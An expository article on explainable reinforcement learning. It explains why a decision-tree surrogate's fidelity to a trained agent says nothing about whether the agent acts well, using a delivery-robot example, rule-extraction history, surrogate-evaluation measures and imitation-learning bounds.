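# Describing a reinforcement-learning agent faithfully and judging whether it acts well

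## Two questions about a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. People have used it to train programs that play board games, steer drones and run simulated power grids. Training usually produces a neural network, which uses thousands or millions of numbers to turn a description of the situation into an action. A person can learn almost nothing about what the program will do next by reading those numbers. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such programs understandable. One of its standard methods is to fit a simple model that people can read, often a decision tree, to the network's choices.

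One can ask whether the tree describes what the network does, and whether what the network does is any good. These questions need different evidence, but they are easy to confuse, mostly because the first comes with a convenient score and the second often doesn't.

### States, rewards and policies

The trained system, called the *agent*, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives a *state*, a list of features such as position and battery charge, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number, and moves to a new state. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function specifies the probability of each next state given the current state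 and action. One run from start to finish, such as a game or a delivery, is an *episode*.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, and many tasks discount the later rewards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives at the third step adds only 8.1 to the return. Episodes usually involve chance, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return in the given task. A policy's *optimality gap* is how far its expected return falls below that of an optimal policy.

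Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork. The left route gives a reward of 10, the right route gives 6, and the episode ends after either one. The optimal policy is to go left. The trained agent always goes right, so its return is 6, or 60 per cent of the best possible, and its optimality gap is 4.

Training can easily produce such an agent. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state, and after every try it moves the estimate part of the way towards the result. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the robot happens to go right on its first trip, earning 6. If the algorithm moves the estimate halfway, the estimate for "right" becomes 3. A robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate will then keep going right. The estimate for "right" climbs to 4.5, then 5.25, and on towards 6, while the estimate for "left" stays at 0 because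 the robot never goes left. Designers add random exploration to prevent this, which works at a single fork but less well when the better route begins with forty unrewarding steps.

### How a tree comes out of an agent

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that researchers fit to an agent's actions. (Researchers can instead train a readable policy from the start, so there is no second model to compare it with.) Saulières counted 34 works that fit a surrogate to a policy, 17 of which used a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is the nearest target less than two cells away?", and each branch ends in a leaf that names an action.

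*Distillation* means training the surrogate on states labelled with the agent's own actions. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used it on teams of simulated drones that search a grid for targets and send each other messages, and their procedure is a typical one:

1. They ran the trained drones for 1,000 episodes.
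2. They recorded 100,000 pairs, each made up of a state and the action the network took in it.
3. They fitted a tree for each drone with CART, a standard algorithm. CART looks for the question that best separates the recorded actions from one another, splits the data on it, and repeats the search within each half until it reaches a depth limit.
4. They tested the trees on 20,000 further pairs that had played no part in the fitting.

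The trees picked the network's action in 97.9 per cent of the test states. Much of that success came from how Farooq and Iqbal described the states. Agreement was only 78.2 per cent with the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, and raising it took 50 purpose-built features. A tree can also be hard to read. At a depth of 15, each one contained about 1,800 questions.

This recipe has a weakness, because a surrogate that takes control makes small mistakes that lead it into states the agent never visited and the training data never covered. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with a method named VIPER, which later work on tree surrogates often uses as a reference point. The network is in control for the first round, and the newest tree takes over in each later one. The network then labels every state the tree reaches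 with the action it would have taken there. VIPER fits each new tree to the pooled data from all rounds so far and keeps the best tree at the end. This covers the states better, but the labels still come from the network, so the label at the robot's fork would be "right" in every round.

The vocabulary can hide this. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) calls the network the teacher and the tree the learner, which suggests that the network has the right answers. Bastani and colleagues call the network the *oracle* and write it as $\pi^*$, the field's usual symbol for an optimal policy. In the imitation-learning literature, an oracle is the policy that the learner copies, whether or not that policy is good. Elsewhere the word can mean an optimal policy, as it does in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026),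 where the benchmark consists of tasks whose best policy is known.

### What fidelity measures

*Fidelity* is the share of states, drawn from a stated set, in which the surrogate chooses the agent's action. For a tree $T$, an agent's policy $\pi$ and a set of test states $D$,

$$\text{fidelity}(T,\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}[\,T(s)=\pi(s)\,]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ, so the formula gives the fraction of states in which they match. For the drones, 97.9 per cent means roughly 420 mismatches in 20,000 states.

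In the robot example, 1,000 recorded trips give 1,000 copies of the same pair, the fork and "right". The tree fitted to them has a single leaf, "at the fork, go right". It matches the agent on all 200 further trips, so its fidelity is 100 per cent. The fidelity calculation does not use the payments of 10 and 6. Swapping them would make the same agent optimal, but the fidelity would still be 100 per cent.

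The words "drawn from a stated set" matter because a surrogate's fidelity score generally depends on which states it is tested on. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, lists several reasonable choices: the states that the agent visits, the states that the surrogate would visit if it were in control, or states that someone has picked out as interesting. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without its set of states. For example, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, report 78.3 per cent agreement between a tree and the network it copies, but they collected their data only when at least one power line was carrying more than 85 per cent of its limit. Agreement might be higher or lower when the lines are less loaded.

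The formula is also meant for actions that come from a short list. When an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force on a cart, a tree will almost never match it exactly, so researchers measure how far off the tree is. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for agents of this kind, uses the mean squared error between the surrogate's action and the agent's.

A surrogate with high fidelity is *faithful* in the sense that it accurately describes the agent's behaviour on those states, but it may base its choices on different information from the network. In the power-grid study, the network's choices depended mostly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree relied mostly on which part of a substation each element was connected to, yet the two often chose the same action. Some researchers also want explanations to reflect the agent's underlying decision process. *A Survey of Explainable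 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which predates Saulières's survey, takes this view and warns against justifications made up afterwards. This is a reasonable aim, but agreement on actions can't show that a surrogate meets it.

### Four combinations

Whether the agent acts well is a question about the task. An action or policy is *correct* if it is good for the task by some standard. The standard has to be stated because it could be the reward, a written specification, or the goal the designers had in mind. The table below uses the reward as the standard.

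| | Good agent: always goes left, return 10 | Bad agent: always goes right, return 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful tree** | "At the fork, go left." Fidelity 100%. The reader learns what the robot does, and the robot does well. | "At the fork, go right." Fidelity 100%. The reader learns what the robot does, and the robot loses 4 on every trip. |
| **Unfaithful tree** | "At the fork, go right." Fidelity 0%. The reader blames the robot for a loss it never makes. | "At the fork, go left." Fidelity 0%. The reader credits the robot with a choice it never makes. |

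The two cells in the top row have the same fidelity score, so someone who sees only that score cannot tell which robot is making deliveries.

The tree in the bottom right cell mispredicts the robot but chooses the better branch at the fork, so it would earn 10 if it took over the steering, where the robot earns 6. Milder versions of this do happen. Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree departed from its network in about a fifth of the test states, yet earned 23.3 per cent more reward when it ran the simulated grid itself. This is useful to someone who wants a better controller, but someone using the tree to predict the network would be wrong about a fifth of the time, in just the conditions where a mistake has serious consequences.

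Even a score that involves reward can leave open whether the agent acts well. ORCAID's evaluation divides the reward each surrogate earns by the reward of the agent it copies, which is a sensible way to measure how much reward is lost in copying. The robot and its faithful tree both earn 6, so the ratio is a perfect 1, but the comparison leaves out the better route.

Scoring the agent's actions against a list of right answers, as in a spelling test, wouldn't fix this. Bewley points out that these tasks have no such list, because performance is measured by return, and very different policies can earn the same return. If both routes at the fork gave a return of 10, a robot that always went left and a robot that always went right would disagree on every trip and both be optimal. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026)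 also allows for equally rewarding strategies that differ greatly in substance. So an action that doesn't match one optimal policy isn't necessarily a mistake, and should be judged by how much return it gives up.

### Why the best policy is usually unknown

At the fork, finding the optimal policy takes one comparison, 10 against 6. The general method extends that comparison to every state. Write $V^*(s)$ for the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Then

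$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation. With a few thousand states and known probabilities $p$, a computer can solve them all, and the optimal policy is to take the maximising action in every state.

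In the tasks people bring to reinforcement learning, the probabilities tend to be unknown or the states far too numerous, and often both. If someone could compute the best policy directly, there would be little reason to train an agent. The rules of chess are exact and public, so the only obstacle is the number of states. Computers have solved checkers, but chess, with something like $10^{120}$ possible games, remains unsolved. Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by reinforcement on games against itself, plays about as strongly as the leading program Stockfish, according to Báo Mới's *Google DeepMind và OpenAI đối mặt thách thức giải mã cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report. Leela beats every human player, but nobody knows how far its play over a whole game falls short of perfect. The simulated power grid is harder in one respect, because its states are lists of continuous measurements and nobody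 could write out one equation per state. Its controller picks one of 219 actions every five minutes for up to three weeks.

Without the optimal policy, judging the agent requires some other *outside standard*, meaning anything independent of the agent that can show whether its actions are good or bad. One option is a *reference policy* whose quality is known independently of the agent. Another is a specification, such as "never block the fire exit". A third is a test on a changed task, such as moving the higher reward to the other route and observing which way the robot goes without retraining.

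A known upper limit on the return is sometimes enough to judge an agent without knowing the optimal policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), an agent balancing a pole on a cart reached the maximum reward, so no policy can do better by that reward. Survival on the power grid also has an upper limit, the full three weeks. Dmitruka and Freivalds's network reached it in 37 of 100 test episodes and the tree in 59, so at least 22 of the network's failures were avoidable. The tree's results cannot show whether a better controller would have kept the grid running in the 41 episodes where the tree failed.

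## Why one model cannot serve both purposes

In the power-grid study, the tree copied the network imperfectly but was a better controller. Researchers saw this pattern long before anyone distilled reinforcement-learning agents, when they were turning small neural networks into written rules. Most of those networks were classifiers, which assign a label, such as "will repay", to a case, such as a loan application. Every test case had a right answer, so researchers could easily count how often the rules matched the network but were wrong, or differed from it but were right.

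### Four criteria for extracted rules

The work began at the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant extracted rules from a simple network to explain its inferences, according to Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*. By the middle of the 1990s there were many competing methods. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules*, reviewed them and argued that people might never get the full benefit of neural networks without some way of explaining them. They also proposed four criteria for judging a set of extracted rules, which Zhou defines as follows:

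- **Fidelity:** how often the rules give the same label as the network.
- **Accuracy:** how often the rules give the right label.
- **Consistency:** whether rules extracted in different training sessions label the test cases in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility:** how easy the rules are to read, which researchers measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

A good method was supposed to do well on all four. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) is typical of the period. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. They reported trees that were accurate, comprehensible and highly faithful to the network.

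### Where fidelity and accuracy conflict

Zhou ran into trouble with a method of his own. In one configuration it produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and in another it produced rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity. The four criteria gave no reason to prefer either. He wrote the two scores side by side:

$$\text{fidelity}_R = 1 - \Pr\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}$$

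$$\text{accuracy}_R = 1 - \Pr\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of test cases, $f_R(x)$ is the label from the rules, $f_N(x)$ is the label from the network and $h(x)$ is the right label. If the network is always right, $f_N = h$ and the scores are equal. But whenever the network gets a case wrong, the rules can match the network or the right answer, but not both.

Suppose a bank tests a network on ten loan applications whose outcomes it already knows. The network gets eight right, and it approves two people who went on to default. Now take three sets of rules that agree with the network on the eight easy cases and differ only on the two defaulters:

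| What the rules do with the two defaulters | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both, as the network does | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Approve one and refuse the other | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Refuse both | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

No set of rules can score ten on both fidelity and accuracy. The two scores can add up to 18 at most, because on each of the two cases the network gets wrong, the rules can match the network or the correct answer but not both. On the other eight cases, a mislabel lowers both scores by a point. Fidelity and accuracy can therefore rise together while the rules are still crude, which makes the conflict easy to overlook.

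Zhou notes that several research groups had found extracted rules that labelled new cases more accurately than the original network. Raising the fidelity of those rules to 100 per cent would have reduced their accuracy to the network's level.

### Extraction using networks and for networks

Zhou concluded that researchers had been pursuing two goals under one name. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is a readable model that does the task well, and people can throw the network away once they have that model. Fidelity to the network has no bearing on this goal, so Zhou drops it and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. If this is the bank's goal, it should take the rules that refuse both defaulters.

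In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand a network that people have already trained. Zhou therefore drops accuracy as a criterion and keeps fidelity, adding that rules more accurate than the network are "not desirable". Such rules can mislead their readers. Suppose the bank keeps using the network but gives its auditors the rules that refuse both defaulters. The auditors will wrongly conclude that the bank turns such people away, and will miss the two cases they most need to know about.

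Zhou thought the main goal was to get an accurate model that people can read, and called understanding the network secondary. He reasoned that people accept an unreadable network only because it is more accurate than the alternatives, so they really want accuracy in a readable form. This reasoning fits a bank that is free to replace its software, but it fits less well when someone else owns the model or when no readable model is nearly as accurate.

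Later papers on classifiers differ in which purpose they choose. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) reports fidelity rather than accuracy because it aims to mimic the black box. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes the same two tasks and classes existing methods for tree ensembles, which are large collections of decision trees, as ways to build better readable predictors. The same software can do both tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that a program that finds the best small tree for a set of right answers will find the best small copy of a network if those answers are replaced with the network's outputs. The finished tree does not show which set of labels was used.

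*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) is a clear case of extraction for a model. The researchers trained some models to predict death and others to predict a combined outcome of death or dependency, and made three deliberately flawed copies of each. A language model that could only query these models built a surrogate of each one. The study scored every surrogate against the model under audit, flaws included. The language model's surrogates had an average error of 0.126 in log-odds (a scale for expressing probabilities), against 0.186 for the analyst in the comparison. A surrogate that corrected a planted flaw would score worse, which is appropriate because the auditor's job is to find the flaw.

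For the other goal, a black box may not be the best starting point. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) reports that when a firm needed a simple rule for choosing whom to target, simplifying a black-box policy gave less profit than searching the data directly for the best simple rule. The direct approach is harder with agents. Bewley observes that reinforcement learning commonly needs tens of millions of samples, and that decision trees suit it poorly because they lack the smooth error measure that the training algorithms rely on. A trained network can therefore still be a useful starting point for getting a readable policy.

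### A faithful copy that loses what made the network good

In the loan example, the rules differ from the network where the network is wrong. A surrogate can also differ from the network where the network is right, and a high fidelity score can hide this. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested how much of a network's accuracy a close copy keeps. The study compared three models on each of four labelled datasets with numeric targets: a linear model fitted to the true values, a neural network fitted to the same values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions.

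The score throughout is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a target that a model's predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. Fidelity is the $R^2$ of the surrogate $g^*$ with the network's own output $f$ as the target:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g^*(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The true values don't appear in this formula. Eshbaugh's tables give these results:

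| Dataset | Surrogate's fidelity to the network | Surrogate on true values | Plain linear model on true values | Network on true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Concrete strength | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| California house prices | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

(Eshbaugh's discussion of the insurance data gives the surrogate's score on true costs as 0.67, which would put it well below the plain linear model. Both results tables have 0.78, and the exact figure in the discussion, 0.6659, is also the fidelity score for concrete, so it is probably a copying error.)

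On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicted real costs no better than a linear model trained without the network. This is because the network's predictions are close to the true costs, so the best straight-line fit to the predictions is nearly the same as the best straight-line fit to the costs. The network's advantage came from patterns that a straight line can't express, all of which were in the 8 per cent that the surrogate missed. Eshbaugh mentions smoking and age as likely sources.

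These were small networks with linear surrogates, and a tree might have kept more of the advantage, but the general point doesn't depend on the type of surrogate. *Faithful to What?*, a later, retitled version of the paper, states that fidelity measures alignment with a learned model, not with the process that generated the data.

### What changes when the model is an agent

Zhou's argument depends on a right answer $h(x)$ for every case, which reinforcement learning doesn't supply. Bewley replaces accuracy with the expected return that the surrogate earns when it performs the task itself. The dilemma remains, because a surrogate cannot both behave like a poor agent and earn a high return.

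The fidelity score can still change a great deal depending on which states are in the test set. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten decisions on its usual route, and a tree matches it on all but the second, where the tree turns into a side corridor that the robot never enters. In the states that the robot visits, the tree's fidelity is 90 per cent. If the tree steers instead, it matches the robot at the first decision, turns into the corridor at the second, and then faces eight decisions there, where it had no training data. If it picks what the robot would have picked in two of those eight, its fidelity in the states that it visits itself is 30 per cent, although neither the tree nor the robot has changed. Researchers call this drift into different states *covariate shift*.

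Bewley lists six quantities that someone might reasonably want to optimise. He writes $B$ for the black box (the agent) and $W$ for the white box (the surrogate).

| Measure | What it compares | When it is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| $F_B$ | Actions, in states the agent visits | Describing the agent as it normally runs |
| $F_W$ | Actions, in states the surrogate visits | Training a surrogate that will have to steer |
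| $F_{\text{interesting}}$ | Actions, in states someone has selected | Answering a particular question, such as what the agent does near a crash |
| $\bar V_W$ | Nothing; it is the surrogate's own expected return | Replacing the agent |
| $\lvert \bar V_W - \bar V_B \rvert$ | The two expected returns | Matching the agent's level of performance by any means |
| $\Delta(\rho_W, \rho_B)$ | How often each policy meets each pair of state and action | Reproducing the agent's behaviour as a whole |

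A surrogate with a perfect score on the last measure would be identical to the agent, with perfect fidelity and the same return, because only one policy can produce a given pattern of states and actions. But a tree small enough to read will rarely get a perfect score, and Bewley points out that when the score is imperfect, improving it needn't improve either fidelity or return.

He objects that researchers often train a surrogate on one of these measures and then report another. He cites trees for a Mario game and for simulated driving whose fidelity and performance didn't rise and fall together, and he doubts that properties proved of VIPER's tree also hold for the network. He advises researchers to choose a purpose first. Those building a readable controller should not pursue fidelity for its own sake, and those studying an agent should use the surrogate as a scientific instrument and never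 put it in control.

Six years later, the two purposes are still mixed together. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* has "explainable" in its title, but its primary goal is a tree that can replace the pole-balancing network without a loss in control quality. The tree keeps the pole up in all 50 validation episodes, each 1,000 steps long, but it does so by switching rapidly between a few fixed levels of force, whereas the network makes fine, continuous adjustments. This may be acceptable in a replacement if the motor can withstand it, but a reader who took the tree as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the network also switches between fixed levels of force.

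### Is there a halfway point?

Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals. Some methods do appear to stand at one.

The most direct attempt is Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction, or FIPE, which Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tested on small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Their goal was explanation, and they objected that existing methods favour reward. VIPER, for instance, weights each disagreement with the network by how much return the worst action in that state would lose. FIPE adds a penalty for disagreeing with the agent:

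$$R_t = U_t(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

$U_t(s)$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, and the bracketed term is the difference between the probabilities that the agent and the surrogate assign to an action. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the trade-off between return and fidelity.

The robot at the fork illustrates the effect of this exchange rate. The agent always goes right and earns 6. A tree that goes right scores 6 with no penalty, and a tree that goes left scores $10 - \eta$. The best tree goes left if $\eta$ is below 4 and right if it is above 4, and neither tree is a compromise between describing the agent and acting well. With many separate forks and a tree detailed enough to treat each one on its own, an intermediate $\eta$ gives a mixture, but a bad one for anybody studying the agent. With $\eta$ at 4, the tree copies every mistake that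 loses the agent less than 4 and corrects every mistake that loses more, so it shows the trivial errors and leaves out the most serious ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty need not reduce return, because with enough data the surrogate converges on the agent and the penalty shrinks to zero. This requires a readable model that can represent the agent, and they acknowledge that such a model may not exist. It also requires a good agent. At the fork, a surrogate that converges on the robot gets 4 less return than it could on every trip.

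Their experiments partly support the idea. On a small map with three units on each side, FIPE's tree agreed with the agent 89.3 per cent of the time and won 87.7 per cent of its games, while VIPER's tree agreed 66.0 per cent of the time and won 77.8 per cent. So the penalty can improve both scores when the surrogate is still making mistakes of its own, as the eight easy loan cases would suggest.

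On a larger map, with eight units on each side, agreement and win rate diverged. The five surrogates that Liu and colleagues compared there all agreed with the agent between 76.5 and 79.1 per cent of the time, but their win rates ranged from 0.7 to 78.8 per cent. The surrogate with the highest agreement, a tree, won 24.0 per cent of its games. The one that won most often, a different type of classifier called a support vector machine, agreed 76.9 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also propose an overall score that averages reward and agreement. On this map, that score would rank the support vector machine first, almost entirely because of its reward. The ranking is fine for someone who wants to win, but of little use to someone who wants to know what the agent does. Bewley's claim is therefore a good argument against a single blended score, although a fidelity penalty can be a sensible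 training aid for someone who has already decided what the surrogate is for.

Hybrid models are a more serious challenge. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes systems in which readable rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. Bewley's two options don't quite cover such a system, because it replaces the black box in only some cases. Still, only one goal applies to each case. The rules should do the task well in the cases they decide, and any explanation of the black box should be faithful in the rest.

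### A tree that also predicts the agent's return

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) presents a surrogate that covers both what the agent does and how well it fares, which might seem to break Bewley's own rule. An ordinary tree groups states in which the agent takes the same action. TripleTree groups states that are alike in three ways: the agent's action, the return the agent goes on to collect, and how the state changes at the next step. The user sets a weight for each. In tests on a simulated road, a large enough tree grown with equal weights predicted actions almost as well as a tree grown for actions alone. The equal-weight tree was noticeably worse at predicting return than a tree grown to predict return.

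The three predictions involve a trade-off, but they all describe the same agent in its environment. Bewley and Lawry never use the tree for control, so TripleTree belongs with extraction *for* a model. It gives a richer description than a list of actions.

The return that it predicts, which Bewley and Lawry call value, is easy to misread. For each recorded step $t$ they compute

$$V_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k R_{t+k}$$

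from the rewards that the agent actually received until the episode ended $T$ steps later. This estimates what the agent earns from that state if it carries on in its usual way. The quantity $V^*(s)$ from the previous section is what the best possible policy would earn. At the fork, TripleTree would correctly report a value of 6. The 10 on the left route would appear nowhere in the tree, because the robot never goes there and so never records it. The optimality gap is the difference between the two numbers, and the tree contains only one of them.

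On the simulated road, the agents followed optimal policies that Bewley and Lawry had computed beforehand, so the values in those trees were about as high as they could be. We know this from the computation and not from the trees, because a tree grown from a mediocre driver would also contain values, and nothing in it would mark them as poor.

Value can expose a weakness when something outside the tree shows that a higher value is achievable. Bewley and Lawry also applied TripleTree to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, the highest-scoring one for that task in a public collection. The tree showed that the agent earned more when it approached from the left than from the right. From the right, it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. The task is symmetric, so a mirror image of the left-hand approach would earn just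 as much from the right. The agent's right-hand approach must therefore fall short of the best possible one by at least the difference in earnings between the two sides. This doesn't show how good the left-hand approach is, because the agent is compared only with itself.

*ORCAID* turns this kind of comparison into a procedure. After extracting rules from an agent, it uses an adapted version of an earlier method, LEGIBLE, to transform some of them to fit related situations, such as mirror images. It then overrides the agent's choices in those situations with the transformed rules and measures the return again. If the return goes up, the agent had a weakness and the override repaired it. The extracted rules have to be faithful to the original agent, whose return the modified agent then has to exceed.

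## What a fidelity score can and cannot prove

ORCAID's overrides can expose a weakness because someone measures the agent's return before and after them. Even a high fidelity score cannot replace those measurements. This follows from a short argument about the reward that applies to every agent and every surrogate.

### The same agent under a different reward

The delivery robot still always goes right, and the one-leaf tree that copies it still agrees with it on all 200 test trips. The reward is 6 for going right and 10 for going left. The reward for going left then drops to 2, and the robot is not retrained.

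| | Left pays 10 | Left pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's return | 6 | 6 |
| Best possible return | 10 | 6 |
| Robot's optimality gap | 4 | 0 |
| Tree's fidelity | 100% | 100% |

The robot is now optimal, but the fidelity score hasn't changed. Any rule for inferring quality from a fidelity score would give the same result for both columns, so it would be wrong about one of them. The same is true of an imperfect score, because the formula only counts matching actions. Often the tree wouldn't change either. Farooq and Iqbal fit their tree by minimising the number of recorded actions it gets wrong, and that calculation also leaves out reward.

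Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a construction that extends the swap to any task. They were asking whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, and they assumed that the observer already predicts every action perfectly. That is the position of someone who holds a surrogate with 100 per cent fidelity in every state. For any policy $\pi$ that picks one action per state, define a reward

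$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ collects 1 at every step under the reward $R_\pi$, which is the best any policy can do, and loses 1 at every step under $-R_\pi$, which is the worst. A perfect description of its behaviour is equally true in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

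*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues changes to the reward that don't affect which policies are optimal. Doubling the rewards for both routes, to 20 and 12, still leaves left as the better route. So does *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with 0 for end states, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the fork's number is 3, this lowers the reward for both routes by 3, and the robot still falls 4 short. Cutting only the left reward, from 10 to 2, makes right the better route. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on recovering a reward from behaviour, characterises the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A surrogate can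 help someone identify the policy, but it can't show whether the task's actual reward belongs to that set.

Designers train a robot on the real rewards, and training tends to increase return, so a trained agent is probably better than an arbitrary one. The swap is artificial in that respect. But this reason for optimism comes from the training, and fitting a tree to the agent doesn't strengthen it.

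### Return lost by the agent and return lost in copying

Write $J^*$ for the best possible expected return. The surrogate's optimality gap then splits into two parts:

$$J^* - J(T) = \underbrace{\big[J^* - J(\pi)\big]}_{\text{the agent's gap}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi) - J(T)\big]}_{\text{return lost in copying}}$$

This is always true, because $J(\pi)$ cancels. Restore the payments of 10 and 6, and suppose that the tree copies the robot except on one trip in thirty, when the battery is low. On those trips the tree stops at the fork and earns nothing. Its expected return is 6 × 29/30, or 5.8, so

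$$10 - 5.8 = (10 - 6) + (6 - 5.8) = 4 + 0.2$$

The tree's fidelity is 96.7 per cent, and it keeps 96.7 per cent of the robot's return. But its return is only 58 per cent of the maximum possible on the task, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the robot.

Fidelity bears only on the return lost in copying, and higher fidelity isn't always better, because that loss can be negative. A tree that turns left at the fork because of a copying error "loses" 6 − 10, or −4, so its gap from the best possible return is 4 − 4 = 0. Making it more faithful would lower its return by 4 per trip. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports that a tree copied from a spacecraft-landing network earned 233 on average, while the network earned 149. In the same experiments, a tree copied from a network that controls a running robot earned 5,023, while the network earned 8,898.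 Neither comparison shows how far the network was from the best possible return.

A surrogate that matches the agent in every state loses no return. Real scores are lower, so how much return can a surrogate with a 98 per cent match lose?

### What theorems about imitation guarantee

Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how to copy a policy from examples, have worked on this for years. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start with the simplest method, which fits the surrogate to states that the copied policy visits. Let an episode last $H$ steps, let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the surrogate disagree with the agent in a share $\varepsilon$ of the agent's states. They state the result for costs; for returns it reads

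$$J(T) \ge J(\pi) - H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $H$ appears because the surrogate can disagree with the agent at any of the $H$ steps, and the other because one disagreement can lead the surrogate into unfamiliar states, where it may lose up to 1 on every remaining step.

This guarantee is weak for long episodes. The drones' trees had a fidelity of 97.9 per cent. Over 100 steps, the theorem would cap the loss of a surrogate with that score at 10,000 × 0.021 = 210, although no policy can lose more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 would require a fidelity of 99.95 per cent.

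Their own method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is where VIPER's loop comes from, in which the copied policy labels the states that the learner reaches. After enough rounds $N$, at least one of the learned policies satisfies

$$J(T) \ge J(\pi) - uH\varepsilon_N - O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average disagreement of the best available surrogate over the states from all rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $H$. The number $u$ is the most return that a single departure from the agent's action can lose if the agent resumes control immediately.

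The proof considers episodes in which the surrogate chooses the first few actions and the agent chooses the rest. Moving the handover one step later lowers the total reward by at most $u$, and only when the two disagree at that step. After $H$ such moves, the surrogate chooses every action. If the agent can always recover from a wrong step after losing 2, then a disagreement rate of 0.021 over 100 steps leads to a loss of about 4.2, plus the constant. If one wrong step can forfeit the reward for the rest of the episode, $u$ may be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is no better than the simple one.

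Ross and colleagues seek bounds that hold for *any* cost function in the stated range, so the bounds still apply when one reward is swapped for another. The $H^2\varepsilon$ guarantee holds with the same $\varepsilon$ whether the reward makes the agent optimal or the worst possible. It can hold in both cases only because $J(\pi)$, the agent's own performance, appears on the right-hand side. The guarantee limits only how much worse the surrogate can perform than the agent.

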